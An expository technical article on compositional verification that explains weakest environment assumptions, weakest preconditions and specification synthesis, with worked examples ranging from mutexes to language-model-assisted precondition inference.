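# Automatic generation of weakest environment assumptions for compositional verification

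## Components, environments and the assumptions that link them

Compositional verification means proving that a computer system meets a requirement by checking its parts separately. The part being checked is the *component*, and everything it interacts with (other software, people, the physical world) is its *environment*. Few components are safe in every environment. A file library, for example, may work only if the calling program opens each file before closing it. *Automated Compositional Verification*, a set of lecture slides by Păsăreanu, gives this example and one from spaceflight, where a spacecraft may dock only after jettisoning its launch abort system. Conditions like these are *environment assumptions*. Engineers used to write them by hand. Since the early 2000s, researchers have built programs that compute them, in particular the *weakest* assumption, which excludes exactly the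 environments in which the component is unsafe.

### Model checking and state explosion

Most of this work is based on model checking. A model checker takes a finite description of a system and a requirement, and explores every state the system can reach. It either confirms that the requirement holds or returns a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation.

The difficulty is the number of states. A system of ten processes that move independently, with ten states each, has ten billion states. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, calculates that doubling the states per process raises the total above ten trillion, while doubling the number of processes raises it to 100 quintillion. The number of processes therefore matters more than the size of each. This growth is called the *state explosion* problem, and it persists. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing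 and Back*, reviews the standard remedies, such as discarding detail, skipping equivalent states or representing whole sets of states by formulas, and finds that each helps a lot on some systems and little on others.

Model checking can abruptly become impractical as a system grows. Two-phase commit is a protocol by which a transaction manager gets several database servers, called resource managers, to agree on whether to commit a transaction. In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) ran the model checker TLC on this protocol. With nine resource managers, TLC finished in just under ten minutes after generating over 10 million states. With ten, it was still running after an hour and 48 million states. They split the protocol into four pieces and checked the ten-manager version compositionally, which took 1 minute 32 seconds and at most 261,002 states. Giannakopoulou, in *Automating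 Compositional Verification*, reports a similar gap for a model of spacecraft docking software. The check of the whole system ran out of memory after more than 13 million states, while the compositional check never explored more than 60,000 at once.

These are showcase examples. Dardik and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen split can cost more than checking the system whole.

### Why a component needs an assumption

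To check a component alone, a model checker needs a stand-in for the environment. The default is the *most general environment*, which may perform any action it shares with the component, in any order, and may refuse any service the component requires. A component that passes this check is safe in any environment, but one that fails may have nothing wrong with it. Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer therefore called the default overly pessimistic in *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification*, the 2002 paper that introduced automatic generation of weakest assumptions into model checking.

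Their example is a component with several threads that shares a variable with its environment. A mutex, a lock that only one party can hold at a time, protects the variable. Even if every thread in the component takes the lock before touching the variable, the model checker reports a violation, because the most general environment includes programs that ignore the lock. A more useful answer would be that the component is safe if the environment takes the lock too.

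The pessimistic test is almost meaningless for some components. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studied an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. We can treat the controller and the aircraft's dynamics as the component, and the camera and network as the environment. If the position estimates can be anything, no sensible controller will keep the aircraft on the taxiway.

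Before automation, developers wrote environment assumptions by trial and error. They checked the component in the most general environment, and if the counterexample seemed unrealistic, they wrote an assumption that excluded it and checked again. The assumption had to be strict enough to remove the false alarms and still be true of the rest of the system. Meeting both requirements by hand was hard, which limited the practical use of compositional verification.

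### Transition systems, traces and errors

Computing an assumption requires a precise model of behaviour, usually a *labelled transition system* (LTS). An LTS is a tuple ⟨Q, αM, δ, q₀⟩, where Q is a finite set of states, αM the alphabet of visible actions, δ the set of transitions, each labelled with an action, and q₀ the initial state. *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008) uses a small communication channel as its running example. The channel's Input component has three states. It receives an item (*input*), passes it on (*send*), waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*) and returns to its initial state. The Output component waits for *send*, performs *output*, performs *ack* and starts again.

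A *trace* is a finite sequence of visible actions that an LTS can perform from its initial state. For Input, ⟨input, send⟩ is a trace and ⟨send⟩ is not. The *language* of an LTS M, written L(M), is the set of all its traces.

A *hidden action*, written τ, is a step that the environment can neither observe nor block. For example, Output does not take part in *input*, so a description of Input that treats Output as its environment replaces *input* with τ.

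*Parallel composition*, written M₁ ‖ M₂, runs two systems together. Actions in both alphabets synchronise, meaning that both systems perform them at the same time and only when both are ready. All other actions interleave in any order. In Input ‖ Output, the two components perform *send* and *ack* jointly, while *input* and *output* belong to one component each. Either component can therefore block a shared action by not being ready for it.

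Informally, a *safety property* stipulates that some "bad thing" does not happen (Alpern and Schneider, 1986, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*). Formally, every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run that satisfies it (Tripakis, 2019, *Safety and Liveness*). The channel's safety property, Order, requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. Order is itself an LTS, and its language is the set of acceptable sequences. A system M satisfies a property P, written M ⊨ P, when every trace of M belongs to L(P) once we delete the actions that P does not mention.

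To look for violations, the model checker adds an *error state*, π, to the property. In each state, every action that the property does not allow becomes a transition to π. In Order, an *output* at the start leads to π, and so does a second *input* before any *output*. The result is the error version of the property, P_err, and M violates P exactly when π is reachable in M ‖ P_err. π is not reachable for Input ‖ Output, so the channel is correct. It is reachable in one step for Input alone in the most general environment, because the environment can perform *output* before any *input*.

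Finally, the *interface alphabet* is the set of actions in which an assumption about the environment is written. For a component M₁, a property P and an environment M₂, this alphabet is (αM₁ ∪ αP) ∩ αM₂, the environment's actions that also occur in the component or the property. With Input as the component, it is {send, output, ack}. Input never performs *output*, but the action occurs in Order, and an environment that produces outputs at the wrong moment can violate Order without Input's involvement.

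### The triple and the two-premise rule

An *assume-guarantee triple*, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, claims that any system containing M and satisfying assumption A also satisfies property P. Formally, for every environment E, if E ‖ M ⊨ A then E ‖ M ⊨ P. The assumption is also an LTS, and ⟨true⟩ M ⟨P⟩ is the special case with no assumption. Păsăreanu traces this style of reasoning to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981, Jones in 1983 and Pnueli in 1984. Researchers still use it. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) attach such a triple, called a contract, to each component. They used these contracts in a semi-automatic proof about an industrial protocol that runs at the database company MongoDB.

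The definition ranges over infinitely many environments, but a single reachability search can check it. The triple holds exactly when π is unreachable in A ‖ M ‖ P_err. Checking A covers every environment that satisfies it, because every trace of such an environment, restricted to A's actions, is also a trace of A.

Triples combine into proofs about whole systems. The simplest rule has two premises:

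1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M₁ ‖ M₂ ⟨P⟩

If M₁ is safe under assumption A and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together are safe. Showing that M₂ satisfies A is called *discharging* the assumption.

The rule is sound because running M₂ alongside M₁ cannot give M₂ any new behaviour. M₂ must still take part in every action of its own alphabet, and M₁ can only block some of those actions. Suppose M₂ satisfies A, so that every trace of M₂, restricted to the actions of A, is a trace of A. Then M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies A as well. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ means that every system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P, so M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies P.

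Neither premise requires the model checker to build M₁ ‖ M₂, which is where the saving comes from, if there is one. When the full system is safe, some assumption always makes the rule work, since M₂ itself will do for A. That choice gains nothing, because the check of M₁ under A is then as large as the check of the whole system. A useful assumption leaves out most of M₂ and keeps what M₁ depends on. (Systems with more than two components need further rules, or repeated use of this one.)

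### Too strong, too weak, and weakest

For assumptions A and B over the same alphabet, A is *weaker* than B if L(B) is a proper subset of L(A). A weaker assumption allows more traces, so it demands less of the environment. Three candidate assumptions for Input show what can go wrong when an assumption is too weak or too strong. All three appear in the 2008 paper as stages of a learning algorithm.

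The crudest candidate assumption allows *send* and *ack* in any order and forbids *output*. It is too weak, because it allows an environment that acknowledges an item without having output it. Input then accepts a second item, and the run ⟨input, send, ack, input⟩ violates Order. The assumption is also too strong, because it excludes the real Output component, which is safe but performs *output*.

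A better candidate assumption forbids *ack* directly after a first *send* and allows *output* there. Input is safe under it and Output satisfies it, so the two-premise rule proves the channel correct. The proof fails for a variant, Output′, that can accept several *send* actions before it produces an output, because Output′ has the trace ⟨send, send, output⟩, which the assumption forbids. The assumption is too strong here, since Input ‖ Output′ is safe. Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between, and *send* is a shared action, so the extra behaviour of Output′ never happens when the two are composed.

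The weakest assumption for Input requires exactly one *output* between each *send* and the *ack* that follows, and no *output* at any other time. It places no condition on sequences that Input never performs, such as those with a second *send* before an *ack*. Output and Output′ both satisfy it.

The general definition is short. For a component M, a safety property P and an interface alphabet Σ, the weakest assumption A is the LTS over Σ such that, for every environment E that interacts with M only through Σ,

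E ⊨ A if and only if M ‖ E ⊨ P.

The left-to-right direction of the equivalence means that A admits no unsafe environment, and the right-to-left direction means that A rejects no safe one. Giannakopoulou's slides call these properties "safe" and "permissive", and an assumption with both is the weakest.

A single LTS can separate all safe environments from unsafe ones because any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite run. Call a trace over Σ harmless if M, run together with that trace, cannot reach π. An environment is then safe exactly when all its traces are harmless, so the language of the weakest assumption is the set of harmless traces. Giannakopoulou and colleagues proved that for finite-state components this set is always the language of some LTS (unless even the empty trace is harmful), and gave an algorithm that builds the LTS.

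Because of the "if and only if", M₁ ‖ M₂ violates P whenever M₂ fails to satisfy the weakest assumption over the full interface alphabet. If the assumption is only sufficient, M₂ may fail to satisfy it even though M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies P, as with Output′. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) points out that the weakest assumption depends on M₂ only through the interface alphabet, not its behaviour. It can therefore be computed once and used for every environment with that interface.

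Analysing a component this way has three possible results, where traditional model checking has two:

- The component is safe in every environment, because π is unreachable whatever the environment does.
- The component is safe in no environment. In the mutex example this happens if the component's own threads can touch the shared variable without the lock and collide with one another. No outside program can prevent that.
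- The component is safe in some environments, and the tool returns the weakest assumption, which describes exactly those.

Traditional checking reports "false" for both the second and the third result, so it does not distinguish a broken component from one that only needs a reasonable environment. Even with the third result, Giannakopoulou and colleagues note that the generated assumption might be satisfiable only by an environment that holds a certain lock forever, or that the component might deadlock under the assumption and do nothing useful. In either case, the component would be technically safe but almost certainly wrong.

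## Calculating a weakest precondition for a program that calls unknown code

The simplest component to analyse is a program that runs once, from start to finish. Its environment is whatever sets the starting values, plus any code that the program calls but the analyst cannot see. The method for this case predates model checking. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) calculated backward, statement by statement, from the condition that must hold when a program ends to the condition that must hold when it begins. *Schwarz* (2026), a paper on program verification with AI agents, describes such calculations as the basis of many current verifiers.

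### Working backward from the requirement

The condition required at the end is the *postcondition*, R. The *weakest precondition* of a program S, written wp(S, R), holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. For programs without loops, four rules are enough:

| Statement | Weakest precondition for R |
|---|---|
| do nothing | R |
| x := E | R, with E in place of x |
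| S₁; S₂ | wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)) |
| if b then S₁ else S₂ | (b and wp(S₁, R)) or (not b and wp(S₂, R)) |

The assignment rule can seem backwards. Suppose x ≤ 10 must hold after x := x + 1. The new value of x is the old value plus one, so x + 1 ≤ 10 must hold beforehand, which means x ≤ 9.

Now take a program that reads a sensor:

x := sensor(); if x < 10 then y := y − 5

Suppose y ≤ 20 must hold at the end. On the branch that subtracts 5, y − 5 ≤ 20 must hold beforehand, so y ≤ 25. On the branch that does nothing, y ≤ 20 must hold already. The rule for conditionals combines them:

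(x < 10 and y ≤ 25) or (x ≥ 10 and y ≤ 20)

The remaining statement, x := sensor(), has no expression to substitute because the sensor's code is unknown. The standard treatment, given in Gurfinkel's lecture slides *Verification Condition Generation* (2018), is to replace x with a fresh symbol that may stand for any value and require the condition to hold for every value. The result is y ≤ 20, which again assumes the most general environment and is as pessimistic as before. It rejects a start at y = 23 even if the real sensor never reads above 5.

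It is more useful to keep the sensor's reading in the formula as an unknown:

- If y starts at 20 or less, any reading is safe.
- If y starts above 20 and at most 25, the sensor must return less than 10.
- If y starts above 25, no reading helps, because subtracting 5 still leaves y above 20.

So the program is safe with every sensor, with some sensors or with none. A component in a transition system has the same three possible results, but here the condition applies to the value that the unknown code returns.

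### Termination and loops

Dijkstra's definition requires the program to finish. The *weakest liberal precondition* drops that requirement, and so also admits starting states from which the program never ends. An example from Gulwani, Srivastava and Venkatesan (2008), in *Program Analysis as Constraint Solving*, shows the difference. The inputs i and j are integers, and x ≥ y must hold at the end:

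x := 0; y := 0; while x ≤ 100 do (x := x + i; y := y + j)

If i is positive, the loop ends after n rounds with x = n·i and y = n·j, so the requirement holds exactly when i ≥ j. If i is zero or negative, x never passes 100 and the loop runs forever. The weakest precondition is therefore "i ≥ 1 and i ≥ j", while the weakest liberal precondition is "i ≥ j or i ≤ 0".

The weakest liberal precondition is the right one for safety properties, because a program that never terminates never ends in a bad state. The drawback, as with transition systems, is that a component can count as safe because it does nothing useful.

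Loops cause a harder problem than termination. Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop as an endless "or" of the conditions under which the loop finishes correctly after at most zero rounds, at most one, at most two, and so on. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, a thesis chapter, works through a loop that subtracts 1 from x as long as x is positive, with x = 0 required at the end. The successive conditions are "x = 0", then "x = 0 or x = 1", then "x = 0 or x = 1 or x = 2", and so on. A person soon sees that x must be a natural number, and can prove it by induction, but the mechanical calculation never produces that condition.

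The usual way out is an *invariant*, a condition that holds before the loop and that every round preserves. Gurfinkel's example multiplies n by m through repeated addition. Starting from p = 0 and x = 0, with n ≥ 0, the loop adds 1 to x and m to p as long as x < n. The program must end with p = n·m. The invariant is "p = x·m and x ≤ n", and three checks complete the proof:

1. It holds at the start, because 0 = 0·m and 0 ≤ n.
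2. A round preserves it, because x·m + m = (x + 1)·m, and x < n implies x + 1 ≤ n.
3. When the loop stops, x ≥ n. Together with x ≤ n this gives x = n, so p = n·m.

A theorem prover can do all three checks, but someone has to supply the invariant. Dijkstra thought that designing a loop required the "invention" of an invariant, whereas conditionals were reasonably straightforward. A poorly chosen invariant still gives a valid precondition, but one that is stronger than necessary.

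No algorithm can compute the exact weakest precondition for every program. The condition wp(S, true) holds exactly where S terminates, so a procedure that always computed it in a decidable form would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Weakest liberal preconditions are no easier to compute, because wlp(S, false) holds exactly where S never terminates.

Gulwani and colleagues therefore settled for the weakest precondition of a given form. They fix a template, such as a₁i + a₂j + a₃ ≥ 0, and search for whole-number coefficients up to some maximum size. A valid precondition must work for all values of the variables, which is hard for a solver to handle directly. Farkas' lemma implies that a set of linear inequalities has no rational solution exactly when some non-negative combination of them gives a contradiction. This turns the condition on all values into a search for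 the multipliers in such a combination, which a standard solver for Boolean formulas can carry out.

When Gulwani and colleagues required only a valid precondition, their tool returned "false" for every example, which is trivially sufficient because no state satisfies it. Repeatedly asking for a weaker precondition made very slow progress. On the loop above, the tool went through i ≥ j + 127, i ≥ j + 126 and so on down to i ≥ j. They fixed this by accepting only candidates that stop being valid when one boundary shifts or tilts slightly. The tool then found i ≥ j in one round, and most of their benchmarks needed at most three rounds.

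### The weakest specification of an unknown procedure

Finding the condition on the sensor is an example of a more general problem. In *Maximal Specification Synthesis*, Albarghouthi, Dillig and Gurfinkel (2016) looked for the weakest, or most permissive, specifications of a program's unknown procedures that make the program correct. Each specification relates a procedure's arguments to its return values. Suppose the sensor program starts with y ≤ 25 and passes y to the sensor. The weakest specification then requires the sensor to return less than 10 if y is above 20, and allows any value otherwise. If the program does not pass y, the sensor must always return less than 10.

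For a single call on a path without loops, the weakest condition is unique and follows from one formula: for all values of the other variables, the facts known along the path imply the postcondition. Removing the "for all" leaves a condition on the call's arguments and results. Loops require repeated guessing and checking. In one example, a variable l starts at 0, and a loop may call an unknown procedure, lock, any number of times. Each call replaces l by lock(l), and l must then be 1.

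The algorithm first assumes nothing about lock, and the verifier finds a run in which lock returns 0. The weakest specification that excludes this run is "if the input is 0, return 1". The verifier then finds a run with two rounds, in which the second call receives 1, an input the specification doesn't cover, and returns 0. The weakest specification that excludes both runs is "always return 1". Using this specification, the verifier proves the whole program correct.

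When a program calls several unknown procedures, the weakest requirements on them may no longer be unique. Suppose one procedure returns x, another returns y, and the program is correct when x + y ≥ 1. One solution requires x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, and another requires x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0. Neither is weaker than the other, and relaxing the requirement on one procedure means tightening the requirement on the other. There are infinitely many such solutions, since x ≥ c and y ≥ 1 − c works for any c. The joint condition x + y ≥ 1 is unique, but it cannot be checked on each procedure separately.

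In a transition system, an environment that violates the weakest assumption is certainly unsafe, but this guarantee is lost when the requirement is divided between procedures. For example, a pair of procedures that always return x = 1 and y = 0 violates the specification "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1", yet the program is correct. A failed check may only mean that the tool divided the requirement differently from the programmers. The division that the tool of Albarghouthi and colleagues returns depends on its starting guess, which they choose to keep as many of the program's paths feasible as they can.

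Even one procedure can have several weakest specifications if the program calls it twice. Suppose the two results x and y are real numbers and must not satisfy y = x + 1. One weakest specification allows only results above 0 and up to 1, above 2 and up to 3, and so on in both directions. Another allows only the numbers in the gaps between those intervals. No finite formula in linear real arithmetic defines either set, so an algorithm restricted to such formulas cannot return these specifications.

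Albarghouthi and colleagues tested the method on six Windows device drivers from a software verification competition. Checking a driver normally requires *stubs*, short handwritten substitutes for the operating-system routines it calls. The researchers removed the stubs for four kernel routines and for the start-up code, and used the tool to infer what the drivers needed. Inferring each specification took between a fraction of a second and about three minutes. Every specification they inspected allowed all the behaviour of the handwritten kernel stub, and some allowed more. The competition's organisers had already abstracted away the drivers' handling of dynamic memory, so the times are weak evidence of how long the tool would take on raw driver code.

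A specification can also be permissive but useless in practice. If the sensor never returns, the sensor program is safe from any starting value of y because it never reaches its end. *Specification Synthesis with Constrained Horn Clauses* (Prabhu, Fedyukovich and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires specifications to be *non-vacuous* as well as maximal, so the program must still be able to reach its assertions.

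### Preconditions from language models

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models for the step that Dijkstra called invention. *VERDICT* (2026) describes the common pattern as guess-and-check, in which a model proposes a specification, a verifier tests it, and any failure goes back to the model. The tool in *Integrating Symbolic Execution with LLMs for Automated Generation of Program Specifications* (2025) calculates the effect of ordinary statements symbolically and leaves the loop invariants to the model. In one worked example, the resulting summaries include the weakest preconditions for memory safety.

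King, Koutavas and Kovács (2025), in *FuzzFeed*, tried to find weakest preconditions using a language model. The model reads a Java method and writes a second method that returns true when the precondition holds. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of semi-random inputs, then tests this candidate. It first looks for inputs that the candidate accepts but on which the original method fails, which would show that the candidate is too weak. If it finds none, it looks for inputs that the candidate rejects but on which the original method succeeds, which would show that the candidate is too strong. Any such input goes back to the model with a request to repair the candidate.

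In one case, the program copies array a into array b and the result must be sorted. GPT-4o first proposed only conditions on the lengths of the arrays, and the fuzzer found a failing input. The model then added the condition that a must be sorted. The fuzzer next found a successful run that the candidate precondition rejected, because the model had needlessly restricted a third array. The model removed that restriction but also dropped the sorting condition. It took another round to restore it, and the final answer was correct.

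King and colleagues wrote 70 small array programs for the test and derived the right answers by hand. Over five runs, GPT-4o averaged 44 right answers alone and 61 with the fuzzer. The reasoning model o4-mini averaged 67 alone and got all 70 right in every run with the fuzzer. Both models are now old, so their mistakes are more informative than their scores. The fuzzer caught one o4-mini precondition that was right for mathematical integers but wrong for Java's, which overflow. On three programs that swap two values, GPT-4o always overlooked the swap. The fuzzer mostly did not help there, because it could not generate any input that met the candidate precondition, so invalid answers passed untested. King and colleagues therefore call their results only "likely" valid and "likely" weakest.

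*Verification Modulo Tested Library Contracts* (Uppar, Muhammad and colleagues, 2026) addresses programs that call unknown code. Its tool, Dualis, takes a program that calls a large library and looks for *contracts*, which are specifications of the library's methods. The contracts must be strong enough to prove the calling program correct and must also pass automated tests against the real library. A language model can propose contracts from a description of the library, or a symbolic learning algorithm can generate them. The proof covers only the caller and relies on testing to check that the library meets its contracts.

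Uppar and colleagues explain how testing contracts only through the whole program can go wrong. In their example, a program puts only positive numbers into a set, unless a random counter equals 1729, in which case it inserts a negative one. Tests of the whole program will almost certainly miss that event. The false contract "removing an element returns a positive number" then passes the tests, and the tool uses it to prove an incorrect program correct. Testing the library separately would immediately show that the contract is false, because the tester could insert a negative number itself. But contracts that hold only within one program are simpler and easier to find.

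*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) handles larger systems but does not attempt proof. A model infers what each function should do from the way its callers use it, and writes this specification in ordinary language. A specification taken from the function's own code would inherit its bugs. For example, in a C compiler written by an AI, one function rejected the keyword "nullptr" because of a faulty check on the first letter. A specification that a model wrote from that code repeated the fault, but the one based on the callers did not. A model then compares each function with its specification, and the tool reports a suspected bug only if a generated test triggers it. It found 522 new bugs in systems of up to 143,000 lines that their developers had already tested. This is strong evidence that the method finds bugs, but it does not guarantee that a function with no reported bug is correct.

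*Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that verification shows only that code and specification agree, not that the specification is the right one. *AutoFraming* (2026) gives the example of a C function that should add two numbers and store the sum. A language model wrote a contract for it that passed a full proof in the verifier Frama-C but captured only part of the intended behaviour. If the caller asks for the sum to be stored in place of the second number, the function overwrites that number before reading it, so adding 3 and 5 gives 6.

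### An environment that keeps interacting

A precondition restricts the state at one moment, and a procedure's specification restricts one call, so neither can express a requirement on the order of events. Uppar and colleagues describe a function, foo, with a hidden counter that starts at 0. If the argument equals the counter, foo returns 2 and raises the counter by 3. Otherwise it returns 0. So foo(0) returns 2 the first time and 0 on every later call. A specification that relates one argument to one result must allow both results. It cannot express that foo never returns 2 twice for the same argument, even if the caller depends on that.

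The communication channel has the same difficulty. Input is safe only if its environment performs exactly one *output* between each *send* and the *ack* that follows. No condition on Input's starting state can guarantee this. There is also no procedure call to attach a specification to, because Output performs *output* without Input taking part.

An analyst can work around this by adding a variable that records the relevant history, such as a count of the *output* actions since the last *send*. The requirement then becomes a condition on states again, namely that the count is exactly one when *ack* occurs. But the analyst has to know in advance which part of the history matters. An assumption over traces needs no such variable, because the states of its LTS record the history. For a finite-state component, a backward search from the error state can determine which histories those states must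 distinguish, though unbounded data such as the integer y requires additional techniques.

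## Computing the weakest assumption from a finite-state model

For a finite-state component, the weakest assumption can be computed without guessing which histories matter. The algorithm that Giannakopoulou and colleagues published in 2002 builds it from the component's labelled transition system (LTS), a safety property and the environment's alphabet. The researchers added the algorithm to LTSA, an LTS model checker that already supported most of the operations involved. Others later adapted it to systems that use a neural network to steer.

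### A mutex and a writer

The component in the worked example has two parts, Mutex and Writer. Mutex is a lock that either the writer or the environment can acquire and release. Writer acquires the mutex, enters a critical section (the code that updates a shared variable), leaves it and releases the mutex. Each action name starts with W for the writer or E for the environment, so E.acquire means the environment takes the lock.

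The property is mutual exclusion, which requires that the writer and the environment are never in their critical sections at the same time. Its LTS has three states: nobody inside, the writer inside, and the environment inside. The error version sends every entry or exit that this LTS doesn't allow to the error state π, including an exit by a party that never entered.

Mutex takes part only in acquiring and releasing, so nothing in the component stops the environment from entering its critical section without the lock. The actions E.enterCS and E.exitCS occur only in the property. The assumption therefore ranges over E.acquire, E.release, E.enterCS and E.exitCS.

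### Composing, hiding and minimising

In the first step, the tool composes Mutex, Writer and the error version of the property. The resulting LTS contains every way the property can fail in an unrestricted environment. The tool then replaces all the W actions, which are internal to the component, with τ. Finally, it minimises the LTS by merging states that an outside observer could not tell apart, while preserving the traces that lead to π.

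Four states remain besides π. A dash means that the action cannot happen in that state.

| State | The environment is | E.acquire | E.enterCS | E.exitCS | E.release | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | outside, without the lock | 2 | 1 or π | π | – | – |
| 1 | inside, without the lock | 3 | π | 0 | – | π |
| 2 | outside, with the lock | – | 3 | π | 0 | – |
| 3 | inside, with the lock | – | π | 2 | 1 | – |

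When E.enterCS occurs in state 0, the property fails at once if the writer is already in its critical section. Otherwise the environment is now in its critical section without the lock, which is state 1.

Had π been unreachable at this point, the algorithm would have stopped and reported that the component is safe in every environment.

### Propagating the error backward

In state 1, the writer can still acquire the mutex and enter its own critical section. Both moves are hidden, so the environment cannot prevent them. The environment might leave in time in some runs, but that isn't enough, because a safety property has to hold in every run.

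The second step therefore merges a state into π if hidden moves alone can lead from it to π. State 1 is the only such state here. This changes two transitions. E.enterCS now always leads from state 0 to π, and E.release leads from state 3 to π. The environment must not enter the critical section without the lock or release the lock while inside.

If the initial state merges with π, no environment can make the component safe, and the algorithm reports this and stops. It also drops any state from which π is unreachable, since no error can follow. The mutex example has no such states.

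### Allowing for what the environment cannot see

An environment can observe only visible actions, and the component may be in any of several states after the same sequence of them. The third step therefore makes the LTS deterministic by the *subset construction*, a standard method from automata theory. Each state of the new LTS is the set of all states the component could be in after a given sequence of visible actions. The algorithm adds the rule that any set containing π becomes π, because the environment has to avoid every sequence of actions that might lead to an error.

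The step changes nothing in the mutex example, because merging state 1 with π has already removed the only ambiguity. It does matter for the communication channel from Păsăreanu's slides. With Input as the component, the action *input* is hidden, so the environment cannot observe at the start whether Input has received an item yet. An *output* violates Order unless Input has received one. The initial set contains both possibilities, and *output* leads to π in one of them, so the assumption forbids *output* until a *send* occurs, which implies that there is an item to output.

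### The sink state

The LTS still lacks some transitions. In the mutex example these are E.release in state 0 and E.acquire in states 2 and 3. The algorithm completes the LTS by sending every missing transition to a new *sink state*, θ, in which every action is possible and leads back to θ. Then it deletes π and all transitions into it. What remains is the assumption:

| State | E.acquire | E.enterCS | E.exitCS | E.release |
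|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 2 | forbidden | forbidden | θ |
| 2 | θ | 3 | forbidden | 0 |
| 3 | θ | forbidden | 2 | forbidden |
| θ | θ | θ | θ | θ |

In words, the environment may enter its critical section only while it holds the mutex, and must leave the section before it releases the mutex. (It also must not enter twice without leaving, or leave without having entered.)

The sink state θ represents behaviour that the component prevents, so the assumption allows any actions after a trace reaches θ. Suppose a badly written environment tries to acquire the mutex twice in a row and then enters its critical section any number of times. On its own, it has the trace ⟨E.acquire, E.acquire, E.enterCS, E.enterCS⟩. Run together with the component, it gets stuck after the first E.acquire, because Mutex does not take part in a second one. The entries to the critical section never occur, so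 the weakest assumption must allow this environment.

Transitions to the states dropped in the second step also end in θ. That behaviour can occur, but no later action can bring the component to π.

This freedom is justified only if the model is right about which actions the component refuses. Some real locks let a thread acquire them again while already holding them. With such a lock, the second E.acquire could succeed, and the assumption would not constrain what happens afterward.

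Dardik and colleagues' 2024 model checker also uses the last steps outside assumption generation, to turn any error version of a property back into an ordinary property.

### Why the result is exactly the weakest assumption

Let M be the component, P the property, A the generated assumption and E any environment. The theorem is that A is a weakest assumption, meaning that E ⊨ A if and only if E ‖ M ⊨ P.

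The proof relies on the fact that A forbids a trace exactly when M ‖ P_err has a run to π whose visible part is that trace or a prefix of it. Each operation above preserves this property. Both directions then follow by contradiction.

- **If E satisfies A, then E ‖ M satisfies P.** Suppose it did not. Then E ‖ M ‖ P_err has a run that ends in π. E's share of that run is a trace of E, and the rest is a run of M ‖ P_err to π. The two shares agree on the actions of A, because they come from the same run. So E has a trace that A forbids, and E does not satisfy A after all.
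- **If E ‖ M satisfies P, then E satisfies A.** Suppose it did not. Then E has a trace that A forbids, and M ‖ P_err has a run to π with the same visible part, possibly after cutting off the end of E's trace. The alphabet of A includes every action that E shares with M or P, so the trace and the run agree wherever they have to synchronise. They can therefore be interleaved into a single run of E ‖ M ‖ P_err that reaches π, and E ‖ M violates P.

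The second direction is why the alphabet includes the environment's own property actions, such as E.enterCS. If A left them out, the environment could enter at different points in E's trace and the component's run, and a combined run might not exist.

### The assumption as a set of winning strategies

Giannakopoulou and colleagues also describe the assumption as an encoding of all the environment's winning strategies in a game. The component wins if play reaches π; otherwise the environment wins. Treating the component as an opponent covers its worst possible behaviour.

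Backward propagation finds the states from which the component can reach an error through its internal actions alone. The environment can't observe those actions, so the subset construction tracks every state the component might be in, and the environment may take only actions that are safe in all of them.

One small LTS can contain every winning strategy because, in a safety game, the environment wins as long as it never makes a losing move. It can even switch between two winning strategies halfway through, provided that each move is safe given what has happened so far. This would fail if the environment had to achieve something eventually, because a player who kept switching between two strategies might never reach the goal, even if each strategy would reach it on its own.

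The game reading also explains why a component can deadlock under its weakest assumption, since the environment can often win by refusing to play. *Component Verification with Automatically Generated Assumptions* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2005) gives an example with two actions, a and b. The property allows any number of a's and at most one b, which must come first, but the component needs to perform b after its first a. The weakest assumption forbids that b, so the component performs a and then waits forever.

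The 2005 version of the algorithm can exclude such assumptions. During the second step, it also treats a state as an error if removing the transitions to π would leave the component stuck there. It propagates these new errors backward, looks for further stuck states, and repeats until nothing changes. It then does the same after the subset construction, which can create new stuck states. In the example, this also rules out the first a. The result is the weakest assumption that prevents both the violation and this kind of deadlock.

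### What the construction costs

Most of the steps take little computation, but the subset construction can take a lot. An LTS with n states has up to 2ⁿ sets of states, and in the worst case the deterministic version needs a number of states exponential in n.

This happens, for example, with a small artificial component that accepts the actions a, b and c in any order. After any a it may start counting, and it fails if the twentieth action after that a is a c. Besides π, the component needs only 21 states, one for not counting and twenty for the count. But the environment can't see whether a count has started, so it has to avoid c whenever the action twenty steps earlier was an a. It must therefore keep track of which of its last twenty actions were a's. There are 2²⁰ possibilities, so the deterministic assumption has more than a million states, and minimising it afterwards would not help.

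Giannakopoulou and colleagues found nothing like this in their case studies, where propagating the error backward removed almost all the nondeterminism. The rule for π also helps, because any set that contains π collapses and the algorithm never explores its successors. They also expected minimisation to greatly shrink components with narrow interfaces. These reasons for optimism are plausible, but the evidence comes from a handful of models with at most a few hundred states each.

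The computation can run out of memory even before the subset construction, because a component in the most general environment may reach many states that it would never reach in its actual system. If it runs out, the algorithm returns nothing, not even an approximate assumption. This was one motive for learning assumptions step by step instead.

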